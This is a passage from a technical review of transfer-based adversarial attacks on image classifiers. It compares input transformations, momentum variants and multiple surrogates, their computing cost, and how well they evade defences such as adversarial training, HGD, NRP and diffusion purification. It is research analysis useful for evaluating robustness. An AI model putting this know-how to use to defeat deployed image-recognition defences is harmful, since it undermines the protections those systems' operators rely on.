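Admix replaces SI because it already contains SI's five intensities. Applying SI on top would multiply the two sets of factors, producing 25 copies of each mixture but only nine different intensities, from 1 down to 1/256. Each step would then need 75 gradients instead of 15.

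### Nesterov momentum

Nesterov momentum replaces the current image in the gradient computation with

$$x_t^{nes}=x_t+\alpha\,\mu\,g_t.$$

Nesterov momentum needs no extra gradient computations. Lin and colleagues compared it with ordinary momentum for 4 to 16 steps, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. At the same number of steps, the attack with Nesterov momentum transferred better to Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2.

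The printed formula can't explain this improvement. The absolute values of each normalised gradient sum to 1, spread over 268,203 pixel values. After nine steps with μ = 1 and α = 1.6, the look-ahead therefore changes each pixel value by at most 0.00005 on average, on the 0 to 255 scale. The experiments probably divided by the average absolute value instead of the sum. Dividing by the average leaves the sign step unchanged but makes the look-ahead large enough to affect the results.

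In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Nesterov momentum averaged 40.0% and ordinary momentum 38.3%. Most of the gain was on undefended convolutional networks, including a gain of 8.6 points on VGG-16. The two methods were within a point of each other on each of the five defences.

Results for combined attacks are inconsistent. Wang, He and colleagues ran SI, TI and DI with ordinary momentum on the same 1,000 images that Lin and colleagues had used with Nesterov momentum. Against the three networks from ensemble adversarial training, the Nesterov version had an average success rate of 93.5% with four surrogates, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary version. With Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, the Nesterov version did worse, averaging 53.0% against 58.3%. The two studies may also have used different numbers of steps, since Lin and colleagues list 16 and Wang, He and colleagues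 list ten. Such differences could easily outweigh the effect of the type of momentum.

### Results from 2018 to 2022

The first combined attack added DI to momentum. Xie and colleagues tested it in the setting of the 2017 attack-and-defence competition, with a perturbation limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 drawn at random for each batch. They used eight surrogates, four undefended and four adversarially trained. The attack's success rate averaged 73.0% over six target models, 6.6 percentage points more than their rerun of the winning entry, which used momentum alone.

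Three of those six targets were also among the surrogates, so the average includes direct attacks as well as transfer. On the other three, the top defences in the competition, DI raised the average from 35.7% to 51.4%, a gain of 15.7 points compared with 6.6 across all six. On the three shared models, it lowered the average by 2.6 points.

The gain also varied with the defence. It was 24 points against random resizing and padding (the same operation as DI), 18 against an entry that combined JPEG compression with rotation, shifting and zooming, and only 5 against the winning denoiser.

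In 2019, Dong and colleagues combined TI with DI and momentum and reached an average success rate of 82.0% against eight defences, compared with 61.9% without TI. They used four undefended surrogates: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152.

Lin and colleagues added SI and Nesterov momentum to TI with DI, and used ResNet-101 instead of ResNet-152 as one of the surrogates. The attack's success rate averaged 93.5% on the three networks from ensemble adversarial training, compared with 79.6% for TI with DI. On six other defences it averaged 90.3%, compared with 75.6%. The attack was least successful against randomized smoothing, at 71.4%.

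In 2021, Wang, He and colleagues replaced SI with Admix in the combination with TI and DI, using the same four surrogates and ordinary momentum. The new combination's success rate averaged 83.3% over nine defences, 3.4 points higher than with SI. This is lower than the previous year's 93.5% because the defences were different. They included two forms of randomized smoothing, and Admix succeeded against one of them on only 51.4% of images.

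Long and colleagues averaged 95.4% in 2022 by combining their spectrum simulation attack (SSA) with SI, TI, DI and momentum. They used the same four surrogates as Dong and colleagues but a different set of nine defences. Admix with TI and DI averaged 89.8% on that set, so the improvement over Admix was 5.6 points, although the published averages of 83.3% and 95.4% differ by 12.

### Separating transformations from additional surrogates

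Dong and colleagues ran the same attacks on single surrogates and on all four together, so the effect of using several surrogates can be separated fairly cleanly from that of the transformations. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the eight defences they tested. All the attacks use momentum.

| Transformation | Inception-v3 alone | Inception-ResNet-v2 alone | Four surrogates |
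|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| DI | 19.7 | 37.3 | 61.9 |
| TI | 29.5 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| TI and DI | 41.1 | 60.6 | 82.0 |

An attacker who starts with Inception-v3 gains 27 points from the two transformations or 31 from the three additional surrogates. Using both gains 67.5 points, more than the sum of the separate gains. An attacker who starts with Inception-ResNet-v2 gains 35 points from the transformations and 20 from the additional surrogates. Whether the transformations or the additional surrogates help more depends on how good the first surrogate is.

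With stronger transformations, additional surrogates add fewer percentage points to the success rate. In tests by Long and colleagues, using all four surrogates instead of the best single one raised the average success rate of TI with DI from 51.4% to 72.6%, and that of SSA with SI, TI and DI from 87.8% to 95.4%. The SSA combination had much less room to improve, and the additional surrogates removed 62% of its failures, compared with 44% for TI with DI.

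Admix's lead over SI also shrinks in percentage points as success rates approach 100%. With four surrogates, Admix led SI on the three ensemble-trained networks by 7.3 points without TI and DI and by 2.7 points with them. In both cases, Admix failed about a quarter less often than SI. With Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, success rates were far from 100%, and adding TI and DI didn't shrink Admix's lead.

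Adding a transformation can increase transfer to one kind of target model and reduce it to another. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding TI to Admix and DI raised the attack success rate on the first of the ensemble-trained networks from 52.2% to 72.2%, but lowered it on undefended Inception-v4 from 90.5% to 89.0%. The effect also depends on the surrogate. Jiang and Chen found that adding DI can reduce transfer from adversarially trained surrogates.

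There is less evidence on combining newer transformations. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues doesn't cover combinations of attacks from different categories, such as a transformation with several surrogates or with a more elaborate form of momentum.

### Computing cost

Running time depends mostly on the number of gradients per step. The figures below use the original settings, and the last column assumes the attacker computes every gradient on four surrogates.

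| Attack | Gradients per step | Ten steps | Ten steps, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, ordinary or Nesterov | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| DI, TI or both | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| SI, with or without TI and DI | 5 | 50 | 200 |
| DEM | about 5 | 50 | 200 |
| L2T | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| Admix, with or without TI and DI | 15 | 150 | 600 |
| SSA, SIA or BSR | 20 | 200 | 800 |
| DeCoWA | about 30 | 300 | 1,200 |
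| SSA with SI, TI and DI | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The last row assumes that Long and colleagues made five versions of each of SSA's 20 copies, each at a different intensity, which their settings suggest but don't confirm. Targeted attacks, which commonly combine DI, TI and momentum, take more computation because they need more steps. The benchmark uses 300 steps for them instead of ten.

Long and colleagues' comparison with four surrogates gives a rough idea of how much the extra gradients help. Every attack in the next table includes TI, DI and momentum, and the success rates are averages over nine defences.

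| Added component | Gradients per step on each surrogate | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 72.6 |
| SI, Nesterov momentum | 5 | 83.1 |
| Admix | 15 | 89.8 |
| Variance tuning | about 20 | 79.3 |
| SSA | 20 | 92.2 |
| SSA and SI | 100 | 95.4 |

Increasing the number of gradients from one to five adds 10.5 points, while increasing it from 20 to 100 adds 3.2. Variance tuning and SSA differ by 12.9 points with about the same amount of computation.

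Variance tuning passes for an improved form of momentum, but it samples points around the current image and corrects the gradient by

$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla J(f(x'),y)\big]-\nabla J(f(x),y),$$

where x′ is the image with random noise added. In the version that Wang and colleagues print, the attack adds V(x) to the gradient at x. The two gradients at x then cancel, leaving an average over noisy copies, which is an input transformation in all but name.

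*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) calls it unfair to compare variance tuning, which computes several gradients per step, directly with methods that compute one. It compares variance tuning and two similar methods with baselines that use the same random changes to the input and the same number of gradient computations. These baselines can show whether a method contributes anything beyond the random changes and extra gradients.

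### Comparisons at equal cost

Adding more transformed copies of the same kind brings diminishing gains. When Yuan and colleagues ran AITL with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, increasing the number of copies from 5 to 10 raised average attack success against 11 defences by about 7 percentage points, and increasing it from 10 to 15 added about 3 more.

The main comparison in the AITL paper used five repetitions for every method, but in Admix this setting controls only the number of added pictures. If Admix kept its five intensities, it computed 25 gradients per step while AITL computed five, so extra computation can't explain AITL's lead over Admix.

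*Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter rule, giving every attack 21 transformed copies per step. Its own attack, FRO, combines transformations by cutting the image into strips, stretching some and shrinking others, and then tilting the whole image in perspective. With 21 copies each, FRO had the best result in 31 of 51 pairings of a surrogate with another model, compared with SIA, DeCoWA, OPS and two other attacks.

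They also varied the number of copies from 10 to 101, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Success generally rose with more copies, but some attacks gained much more than others, so the ranking of attacks may change with the number of copies. Attacks that use the same number of copies can also require different amounts of computation, since DeCoWA computes about 42 gradients for 21 copies.

Attacks can also be compared at equal running time. *SoK* (2023) compares 20 transfer attacks, including new combinations, by running each for 30 minutes per batch instead of a fixed number of steps. The paper calls the usual step limits arbitrary. Running time includes computation that a gradient count misses, such as the cosine transforms in SSA. But under equal time, faster attacks run for more steps, and some attacks, such as I-FGSM, transfer worse with more steps. An attacker with extra time might do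 better to use it on more copies.

Liu and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison between copies and surrogates. With Inception-v3 as its only surrogate, FRO succeeded on 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% of images against the three ensemble-trained networks, an average of 93.1%. The 2020 combination of SI, Nesterov momentum, TI and DI averaged 93.5% against the same networks with four surrogates. FRO used 21 gradients per step and the older attack used 20, five on each surrogate. The figures come from different papers, but they suggest that better transformations can now make up for having three fewer surrogates, with about the same number of gradients per step.

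## What the transformations gain against undefended and defended models

Published success rates depend on the surrogate, the images, the number of steps and the target models, so figures from different papers rarely match. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark tested 19 input transformations in the same set-up, which makes it easier to compare their gains and see which kinds of model they work against.

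### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues craft adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 surrogate and test them on eight undefended models: four convolutional (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four with transformer layers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). Each attack uses the same 1,000 ImageNet-type images, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps of size 1.6. The attacks usually build on MI-FGSM.

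They also test on five defences: an adversarially trained model, randomized smoothing, diffusion purification, HGD (a denoiser trained on classifier outputs), and NRP (another network trained to remove perturbations).

The table shows success rates in per cent. The published average covers all 13 models, and the last two columns average the same results separately for the seven undefended target models and the five defences. The gradient counts come from the attacks' original settings.

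| Attack | Gradients per step | Published average | Undefended targets | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| TI | 1 | 38.8 | 31.1 | 37.7 |
| SI | 5 | 47.9 | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| DI | 1 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| Admix | 15 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 41.7 |
| DEM | about 5 | 68.1 | 76.4 | 50.2 |
| SSA | 20 | 68.7 | 75.6 | 53.1 |
| BSR | 20 | 74.0 | 84.5 | 54.3 |
| L2T | 10 | 76.4 | 85.5 | 59.2 |
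| OPS | depends on settings | 91.2 | 96.5 | 82.0 |

The published averages include the surrogate, on which all ten attacks succeed at least 97.8% of the time. Excluding it lowers MI-FGSM's average by five points and OPS's by less than one, so the published averages understate the gap between weak and strong attacks.

DEM's lead over Admix shows that more gradients per step don't guarantee a better result. Of the 15 transformations the benchmark lists after DEM, seven score lower, one ties with it and seven score higher. One of the seven lower-scoring methods, which learns which patches of the image to mask, averages 39.7%, barely more than MI-FGSM alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that such results went unnoticed because papers left out relevant earlier attacks.

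Attacks that change how the gradient is computed also compete with transformations. One of these, MEF, searches for regions where the loss stays high all around the adversarial image. It averages 77.5%, more than any transformation except OPS. But it also samples points near the image, so the two categories overlap.

Wang and colleagues warn that many researchers test adversarial images with fractional pixel values, whereas an attacker usually has to save an ordinary image file, which rounds them. They also warn that the newer public weights for ResNet models were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the old ones, so two papers can both report results for "ResNet-50" but use models that differ in robustness.

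### Other evaluations of the same attacks

The ranking changes when each method uses the same number of copies. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, gave DI, TI, SI, Admix and variance tuning five copies each, and DI and TI consistently did best. In one pairing, variance tuning with 20 copies beat DI with a single copy, 68.6% to 65.4%, but DI reached 76.5% when it also had 20 copies.

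Admix did much worse in this comparison than in the 2026 benchmark. Against DenseNet-121, for example, it succeeded on 86.7% of images, compared with 93.8% for SI and 99.0% for DI. Zhao and colleagues implemented each attack with only its core technique, so their Admix presumably mixed in other pictures but left out the darkening that the usual version includes. Their result therefore suggests that mixing alone is a weak transformation, but we can infer little from it about the full attack.

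They explain DI's lead by its greater "input diversity", which they measure as the average change in the surrogate's score for its top class. This average was 0.23 for DI, 0.0004 for SI and −0.035 for Admix. But it is a poor measure of diversity because positive and negative changes cancel out. A transformation that raised the score sharply on half the images and lowered it equally on the other half would have a measured diversity of zero.

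*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* compared variance tuning and two similar attacks with baselines that used the same random changes and the same number of gradients. All three baselines fooled the target models more often than the attacks did. The attacks probably worked because of the altered copies and the averaging.

The same researchers also searched for the best combination of transformations that uses only one gradient per step. The best one combined DI, real shifts of the image, added noise, randomly dropped patches of the perturbation and a form of momentum. It reduced the target models' average accuracy to 42.4% with a budget of 8. Adding SI weakened the attack slightly, raising accuracy to 43.1%, and adding Admix raised it further to 44.1%. The researchers suspect that the combined changes had become too strong.

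They also found that most papers skip the resizing and cropping that a deployed classifier usually applies to its input. Restoring these steps raised the average accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.2% to 87.8%, so leaving them out makes models look a little more vulnerable than they are.

Attacks with equal budgets can produce perturbations of different overall size. Zhao and colleagues measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the perturbation grows. It was 28.1 decibels for a plain iterative attack, 28.0 with DI and 24.9 with momentum. By these figures, momentum increases the root-mean-square change by about 45% and DI by about 1%. Yet DI raised success against DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 99.0%, while momentum raised it to 85.7%. A larger perturbation therefore can't explain DI's gain, though it may explain part of momentum's.

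The choice of target model can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 networks, including spiking networks, whose units exchange discrete pulses. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI beat momentum by 76.3% to 62.0% on VGG-16 but lost by 66.5% to 76.0% on a spiking network derived from a ResNet-34.

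Small differences between attacks can also be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images, and the success rates of the randomised attacks had standard deviations of up to 1.3 points. The 0.6-point gap between DEM and SSA in the 2026 benchmark is too small to rank them.

### Gains by type of defence

In the 2026 benchmark, TI is the only attack in the table above that gains more on defended models than on undefended ones. Dong and colleagues designed TI to get past defences, and researchers often present input transformations as a way to do this. Compared with MI-FGSM, L2T gains 51 points on undefended models and 28 on defended ones, while DI gains 17 and 7.

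The average for the defences hides large differences between them. These are success rates in per cent:

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomized smoothing | NRP | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| TI | 41.7 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
| DI | 41.4 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
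| Admix | 41.8 | 50.7 | 30.1 | 65.1 | 20.7 |
| BSR | 44.8 | 84.7 | 33.2 | 76.3 | 32.4 |
| L2T | 48.6 | 85.5 | 39.6 | 80.2 | 42.1 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

HGD accounts for a large part of the average gain. DI raises the success rate against HGD from 17.9% to 42.0%, and L2T raises it to 85.5%. L2T's average gain on the other defences is only 18 points.

Attacks succeed against HGD about as often as against undefended models. BSR, for example, succeeds on 84.7% of images against both HGD and the undefended Swin, while DI succeeds on 42.0% against HGD and 45.3% against Swin. HGD seems to offer little protection against perturbations that its denoiser fails to remove.

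DI barely affects the adversarially trained model, raising the attack success rate from 40.6% to 41.4%, and most of these errors probably occur without any attack. Wang and colleagues don't report the model's error rate on clean images, but their weakest untargeted attack has a 38.4% success rate against it. Attacks seldom correct a model's mistakes, so its clean error rate is unlikely to be much higher.

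Zhao and colleagues did report the clean error of the adversarially trained model they used, and it supports this reading. The model misclassified 22.2% of clean images, 22.1% after a plain iterative attack, 22.7% after Admix, and 22.9% after either DI or TI. The transformations raised the error by less than one percentage point, and the plain attack did not raise it.

If the clean error in the 2026 benchmark is about 38.4%, the share of otherwise correctly classified images that an attack spoils is roughly

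$$\frac{s-38.4}{100-38.4},$$

where s is the attack's success rate in per cent. This gives 4% for MI-FGSM, 5% for DI and 17% for L2T. The raw scores of 40.6%, 41.4% and 48.6% make the model look much more vulnerable than that.

Randomized smoothing also has a high error rate without an attack, so raw scores against it need the same caution. I-FGSM scores 26.2% against it, and DI scores only 28.8%.

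Older papers reported large gains against defended models partly because they tested on weaker defences. They usually attacked networks trained with ensemble adversarial training and methods that clean the input, and combined attacks now succeed against most of these more than 90% of the time. Even against these weaker defences, DI gained less in the original tests than it did against undefended models.

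### Why TI has the opposite pattern

TI raises the attack success rate against diffusion purification from 13.3% to 32.3%, a larger increase than Admix achieves with 15 times as many gradients. It also raises the rate by 7.5 points against HGD and 5.1 points against randomized smoothing. But it lowers the rate from 28.1% to 19.0% against Swin, from 22.5% to 16.5% against PiT, and from 53.4% to 46.9% against MobileNet-v2.

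Earlier results in *TransferAttack*, the code library behind the benchmark, show the same split with a ResNet-18 surrogate. TI did worse than MI-FGSM on all seven undefended targets and better on all four defences. Against NRP, however, TI gained 10.9 points in the earlier results but lost 1.9 in the 2026 benchmark.

The frequency experiments of Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation. TI blurs the gradient, which weakens fine patterns in the perturbation and leaves coarse ones. Sharma and colleagues restricted the perturbation itself to chosen frequencies and tested how well it transferred. With 𝒟 for the discrete cosine transform, they replaced the perturbation δ by

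$$M(\delta) = \mathcal{D}^{-1}\big(m \odot \mathcal{D}(\delta)\big)$$

and computed the gradient of the loss at x + M(δ). The mask m is a grid of ones and zeros, so the attack can use only the frequencies marked with a one. Different versions kept between 1% and 73% of the frequencies.

Sharma and colleagues built their defended targets from the top four entries in the 2017 attack-and-defence competition, putting each entry's input-cleaning stage in front of the same network from ensemble adversarial training. The stages were HGD; random resizing and padding; a mixture of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations; and median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. They also attacked an undefended NASNet and the adversarially trained network without any cleaning.

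The experiments used perturbations computed on four sets of surrogates, two undefended and two adversarially trained, and tested each on the five defended targets. On average, low-frequency perturbations transferred much better than unrestricted ones, and the cleaning stages added almost no protection against them. HGD, the competition winner, gave no protection at all against low-frequency perturbations computed on the network it was protecting. Restricting perturbations to low frequencies didn't help against the undefended NASNet when the surrogates were also undefended.

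Sharma and colleagues conclude that these defences make a network less sensitive to fine patterns but leave it sensitive to coarse ones. They do not establish whether coarse patterns are inherently harder to defend against or were just rare in the attacks used in training. Undefended networks share weaknesses to both kinds of pattern, so an attacker who avoids fine patterns loses some that would have transferred. This would explain why TI helps against cleaning methods but hurts against Swin.

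Defences that add noise give coarse patterns another advantage. Suppose a defence adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 40 to every pixel value. A change of 16 to a single pixel is then hard to detect. But the average noise over a block of 8 by 8 pixels has a standard deviation of only 40/8 = 5, so a change of 16 to the whole block stands out. A denoiser that preserves the large shapes in a picture may preserve that change too.

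Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast with an attack that uses a trained generator to produce mostly coarse perturbations. It succeeded on 62.0% of images against diffusion purification but on only 3.9% against NRP, whose training included such perturbations. DI showed the reverse pattern, succeeding on 16.1% against diffusion purification and 81.4% against NRP.

Two other results strengthen the frequency explanation without relying on the theory behind TI. The first comes from the patch-wise attack, a gradient-based method in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. When a pixel's change exceeds the budget, this attack spreads the excess over the surrounding pixels, which should make the perturbation coarser. Compared with MI-FGSM, it gains 25 points against diffusion purification and loses 7.5 against Swin, much like TI. Unlike TI, it also gains considerably on ordinary convolutional networks.

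Yu and colleagues tested undefended dynamic networks that first classify a shrunken copy of the image and process the full image only if confidence is low. Shrinking removes fine patterns, so a coarse perturbation should have an advantage. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TI raised the success rate on one such network from 7.7% to 23.7%, while DI reached only 16.9%. But on VGG-16, TI lowered the success rate from 40.9% to 31.2%. TI's effect may therefore depend more on whether the target removes fine detail than on whether it was built as a defence.

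### The attention-region explanation

Dong and colleagues expected TI to work on defended models for another reason, which was that these models rely on different regions of the image. *BlackboxBench* (2023), another benchmark of attacks on unseen models, still uses this explanation, describing TI as making adversarial examples less sensitive to the regions that the surrogate uses to tell classes apart.

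If that were the main reason, TI should also help against undefended models that use different image regions from the surrogate. Transformers and convolutional networks process images very differently, yet TI loses 9 points when attacks transfer from ResNet-50 to Swin. This is only indirect evidence against the explanation, because the benchmark doesn't measure which regions the two models use.

Attacks that really shift the image provide a better test. The blur was meant as a cheap substitute for such shifts, so both should have the same effect if insensitivity to regions is what matters. Zhao and colleagues gave TI several random copies of the image, which makes sense only if their version shifts the image, since blurring a gradient involves no randomness. The effects of the two versions, in per cent, were:

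| Version | Undefended target | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred gradient, 2026 benchmark | Swin: 28.1 → 19.0 | 13.3 → 32.3 |
| Shifted images, Zhao and colleagues | ViT: 21.2 → 34.5 | 13.1 → 16.1 |

Shifting the input helped against the undefended transformer but hardly at all against diffusion purification, while blurring the gradient showed the opposite pattern. Shifting also raised the success rate on VGG-19 from 72.7% to 96.1%. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* also reports that shifting the input is more effective than blurring the gradient, but it tested this only on undefended models.

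The experiments also differ in other ways. The shifted version used five copies per step, more steps and no momentum, and the undefended targets in the table are different transformers. Running the blur and real shifts on the same models with the same number of steps would settle the question. For now, the low-frequency explanation fits more of the results, and the attention-region explanation has little support beyond the heat maps that suggested it.

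Low frequencies don't explain all of these results, however. TI gains only 1.1 points on the adversarially trained model in the 2026 benchmark, whereas Sharma and colleagues found networks from ensemble adversarial training very vulnerable to coarse patterns. Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies never helped them attack a CIFAR-10 model trained on stronger, multi-step adversarial images. They attribute this to the small size of the images, which contain few distinct frequencies. The stronger training could be another reason.

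### Which defences still offer protection

Cleaning the input with a fixed operation now offers little protection. Zhao and colleagues tested three such defences: reducing the number of colour levels, moving pixels around, and random resizing and padding. Even a plain iterative attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of images, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that these defences are generally not useful against perturbations of this size. Such high rates suggest that the defences were applied to the surrogate itself, which makes the attacker's task easier.

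HGD has also lost most of its value as a defense. Xie and colleagues reported that DI with momentum fooled it on only 20.0% of images in the 2017 competition setting, with eight surrogates but often smaller budgets. In the 2026 benchmark, ten of the 19 transformations fool it on more than 70% of images with a single surrogate.

NRP is also weak, since MI-FGSM alone scores 58.5% against it. Diffusion purification resists most transformations better. OPS reaches 88.9% against it, but the next best, MFI, which adds strong noise and fine detail from other pictures, reaches only 46.5%. Zhao and colleagues say that diffusion purification gives a false sense of security, because it did well against direct attacks but then proved vulnerable to several transferred ones.

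They also tested PubDef, a model trained to resist perturbations transferred from 24 public networks. It misclassified only 4.6% of clean images. A plain iterative attack succeeded on 48.7% of images, and adding DI raised this to 85.5%. This test used a perturbation budget of 16, while the original PubDef tests used 4, so the results are weak evidence of how well PubDef works at the smaller budget.

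The gains were smaller against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial system. The plain attack changed the top label on 55% of images, DI on 65%, SI on 66% and Admix on 67%. Zhao and colleagues tested only 100 images per attack, so the differences between the three transformations are too small to rank them.

Of the five defences in the 2026 benchmark, adversarial training is the most resistant to OPS, which scores 60.9% against it. The adversarially trained model already misclassifies about 38.4% of clean images, so OPS causes errors on roughly 37% of the images that the model would otherwise classify correctly. The next-best transformation, DeCoWA, does so on about 20%.

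Part of this may come from the many gradients OPS can use, and Wang and colleagues don't compare attacks with equal compute. They also don't state the perturbation budget used to train the model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, two of the adversarially trained models had been trained with half the attacker's budget. If the same applies here, the 60.9% score doesn't show that adversarial training fails against perturbations of the size it was designed for.

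Changing the surrogate can raise success against adversarially trained models more than changing the image does. In the 2026 benchmark, DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better follow the distribution of real images. It reaches 70.8% on the adversarially trained model, ten points more than OPS. Zhao and colleagues raised success on their adversarially trained model from 22.1% to 62.0% by using an adversarially trained surrogate. Sharma and colleagues made the same change on CIFAR-10 and raised success from 14.4%, barely above the target model's clean error of 12.9%, to 38.1%.

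Using several ordinary surrogates doesn't have this effect. In the 2026 benchmark, an attack on four undefended convolutional networks at once, without any transformation, reaches only 43.4% on the adversarially trained model.

Adversarially trained models resist attacks but lose a lot of accuracy on clean images. Their estimated clean error of about 38% is more than twice MI-FGSM's success rate against HGD. A system that mostly handles ordinary photos could therefore make fewer mistakes with HGD, the weaker defence, as long as attackers use only simple methods.

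## Why averaging over transformed images helps, and when it hurts

Researchers have offered four main explanations of why input transformations improve transfer. The explanations overlap, and most successful attacks fit all of them.

| Explanation | Why a transformation would help | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated ensemble | Each transformed view acts as another surrogate | Several real surrogates should help too |
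| Less gradient noise | Averaging cancels random detail in the gradient | The gain should shrink if the surrogate's gradient has little noise |
| Flatter maxima | The attack ends in a broad region of high loss, which also covers slightly different models | Searching for such regions directly should help |
| Weaker interactions | The perturbation depends less on pixels that only work in combination | Penalising such combinations should help without any transformation |

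Cases where a transformation reduces transfer are more informative. The best-studied one is the harm that DI does on adversarially trained surrogates.

### Ensembles and gradient noise

Model augmentation is based on the ensemble explanation. Attacks on several surrogate models transfer better than attacks on one, but this doesn't show that altered copies of an image provide the same kind of variety as separate models.

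A more direct test is to measure whether a transformation turns the surrogate's gradient toward those of other models. Jiang and Chen compared the gradient signs of an ordinary ResNet-50 with those of three other networks. Averaging over 20 DI views raised the cosine similarity by 0.0053, which means the signs matched at about an additional 0.27% of pixel values. The increase was clearly larger than chance for all three networks, but it was small, and removing noise from the gradient could have the same effect.

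According to the noise explanation, a gradient consists of a signal that other models share and random detail that changes between nearby images. If so, averaging gradients over copies of an image with added Gaussian noise should be enough to improve transfer. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, using DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. The success rate against Inception-v4 was 38.3% for a plain iterative attack, 48.9% with momentum and 79.0% with averaging over noisy copies.

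Removing local noise can't be the whole explanation. If it were, slightly noisy copies should work about as well as heavily altered ones. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, variance tuning, which averages over about 20 noisy copies per step, reaches 52.7%, only 3 points more than DI, which uses one gradient. BSR also uses 20 gradients, computed on copies with shuffled and rotated blocks, and reaches 74.0%. The 21-point gap between BSR and variance tuning suggests that larger changes add variety, as the ensemble explanation would predict.

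### Flat maxima

An adversarial image may lie on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss. Another model's loss has a slightly different shape, so the same image may have a low loss on that model. An image in the middle of a broad region of high loss is less sensitive to such differences.

This explanation is closely related to the previous one. If ξ is random noise, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\nabla_x J(f(x+\xi), y) = \nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,J(f(x+\xi), y).$$

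The left side is the average of many noisy gradients, and the right side is the gradient of a smoothed loss. Smoothing lowers narrow peaks more than broad ones, so for small random changes, the same computation removes noise and favors flat maxima.

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) searches for flat regions directly. It first finds the small extra change n that lowers the surrogate's loss most, then updates the image to raise the loss with that change in place:

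$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n}\; J(f(x+\delta+n), y).$$

RAP averages 53.6% in the benchmark, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM, so searching for flat regions helps. Its average is close to variance tuning's, but the two attacks succeed on different models. RAP reaches 87.8% on VGG-16, compared with 70.8% for variance tuning, but only 26.5% against HGD, the denoiser trained on classifier outputs, where variance tuning reaches 47.5%. Keeping the loss high in the worst direction apparently helps against different targets than keeping it high on average.

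### Interactions between perturbed pixels

Wang, Ren and colleagues base their explanation on game theory. They divide the perturbation into 16 by 16 regions and treat the regions as players that share a reward. The reward v(S) for a set S of regions is the surrogate's highest wrong-class score minus its true-class score when only the regions in S are perturbed. Two regions interact if their joint effect on the reward differs from the sum of their separate effects.

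Suppose that a perturbation has two regions. Each alone raises v by 1, and together they raise it by 5. Their interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. With n regions, the average interaction over all pairs is

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\Omega) - v(\Omega\setminus\{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\big],$$

where Ω is the set of all regions. The first two terms give the effect of region i when all the others are in place, and the last two subtract its effect when it acts alone.

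Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, connect interactions to the curvature of the loss. With H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the clean image, they approximate the sum of all interactions by

$$\delta^{\top} H\, \delta.$$

This measures how strongly the loss curves along the perturbation, so weaker interactions also mean a flatter loss in that direction.

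The same approximation suggests why attacks with many steps transfer badly. If one ignores the sign step and clipping, many tiny steps with a total length of β enlarge the perturbation along a direction of curvature h by a factor of

$$\frac{e^{\beta h}-1}{\beta h}$$

compared with a single step of length β. The factor is 1.05 for βh = 0.1 and 3.2 for βh = 2. Many small steps therefore favour the directions in which the surrogate's loss curves most, which strengthens the interactions.

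Zhang, Wang and colleagues also suggest why this hurts transfer. If the surrogate ranks "dog" second for a cat picture, the attack may concentrate on changing the prediction to "dog", which has less effect on a model that ranks "horse" second. They argue that a surrogate that scores several alternatives almost equally produces weaker interactions and a perturbation that mainly lowers the score for "cat".

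Both papers report a strong negative correlation between interactions and transfer across pairs of ResNets and DenseNets. But each point in their plots averages over images for one attack setting, so the correlation doesn't show that interactions predict which individual images will transfer.

The stronger evidence comes from an attack that penalises interactions:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; J(f(x+\delta), y) - w\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}(\delta)].$$

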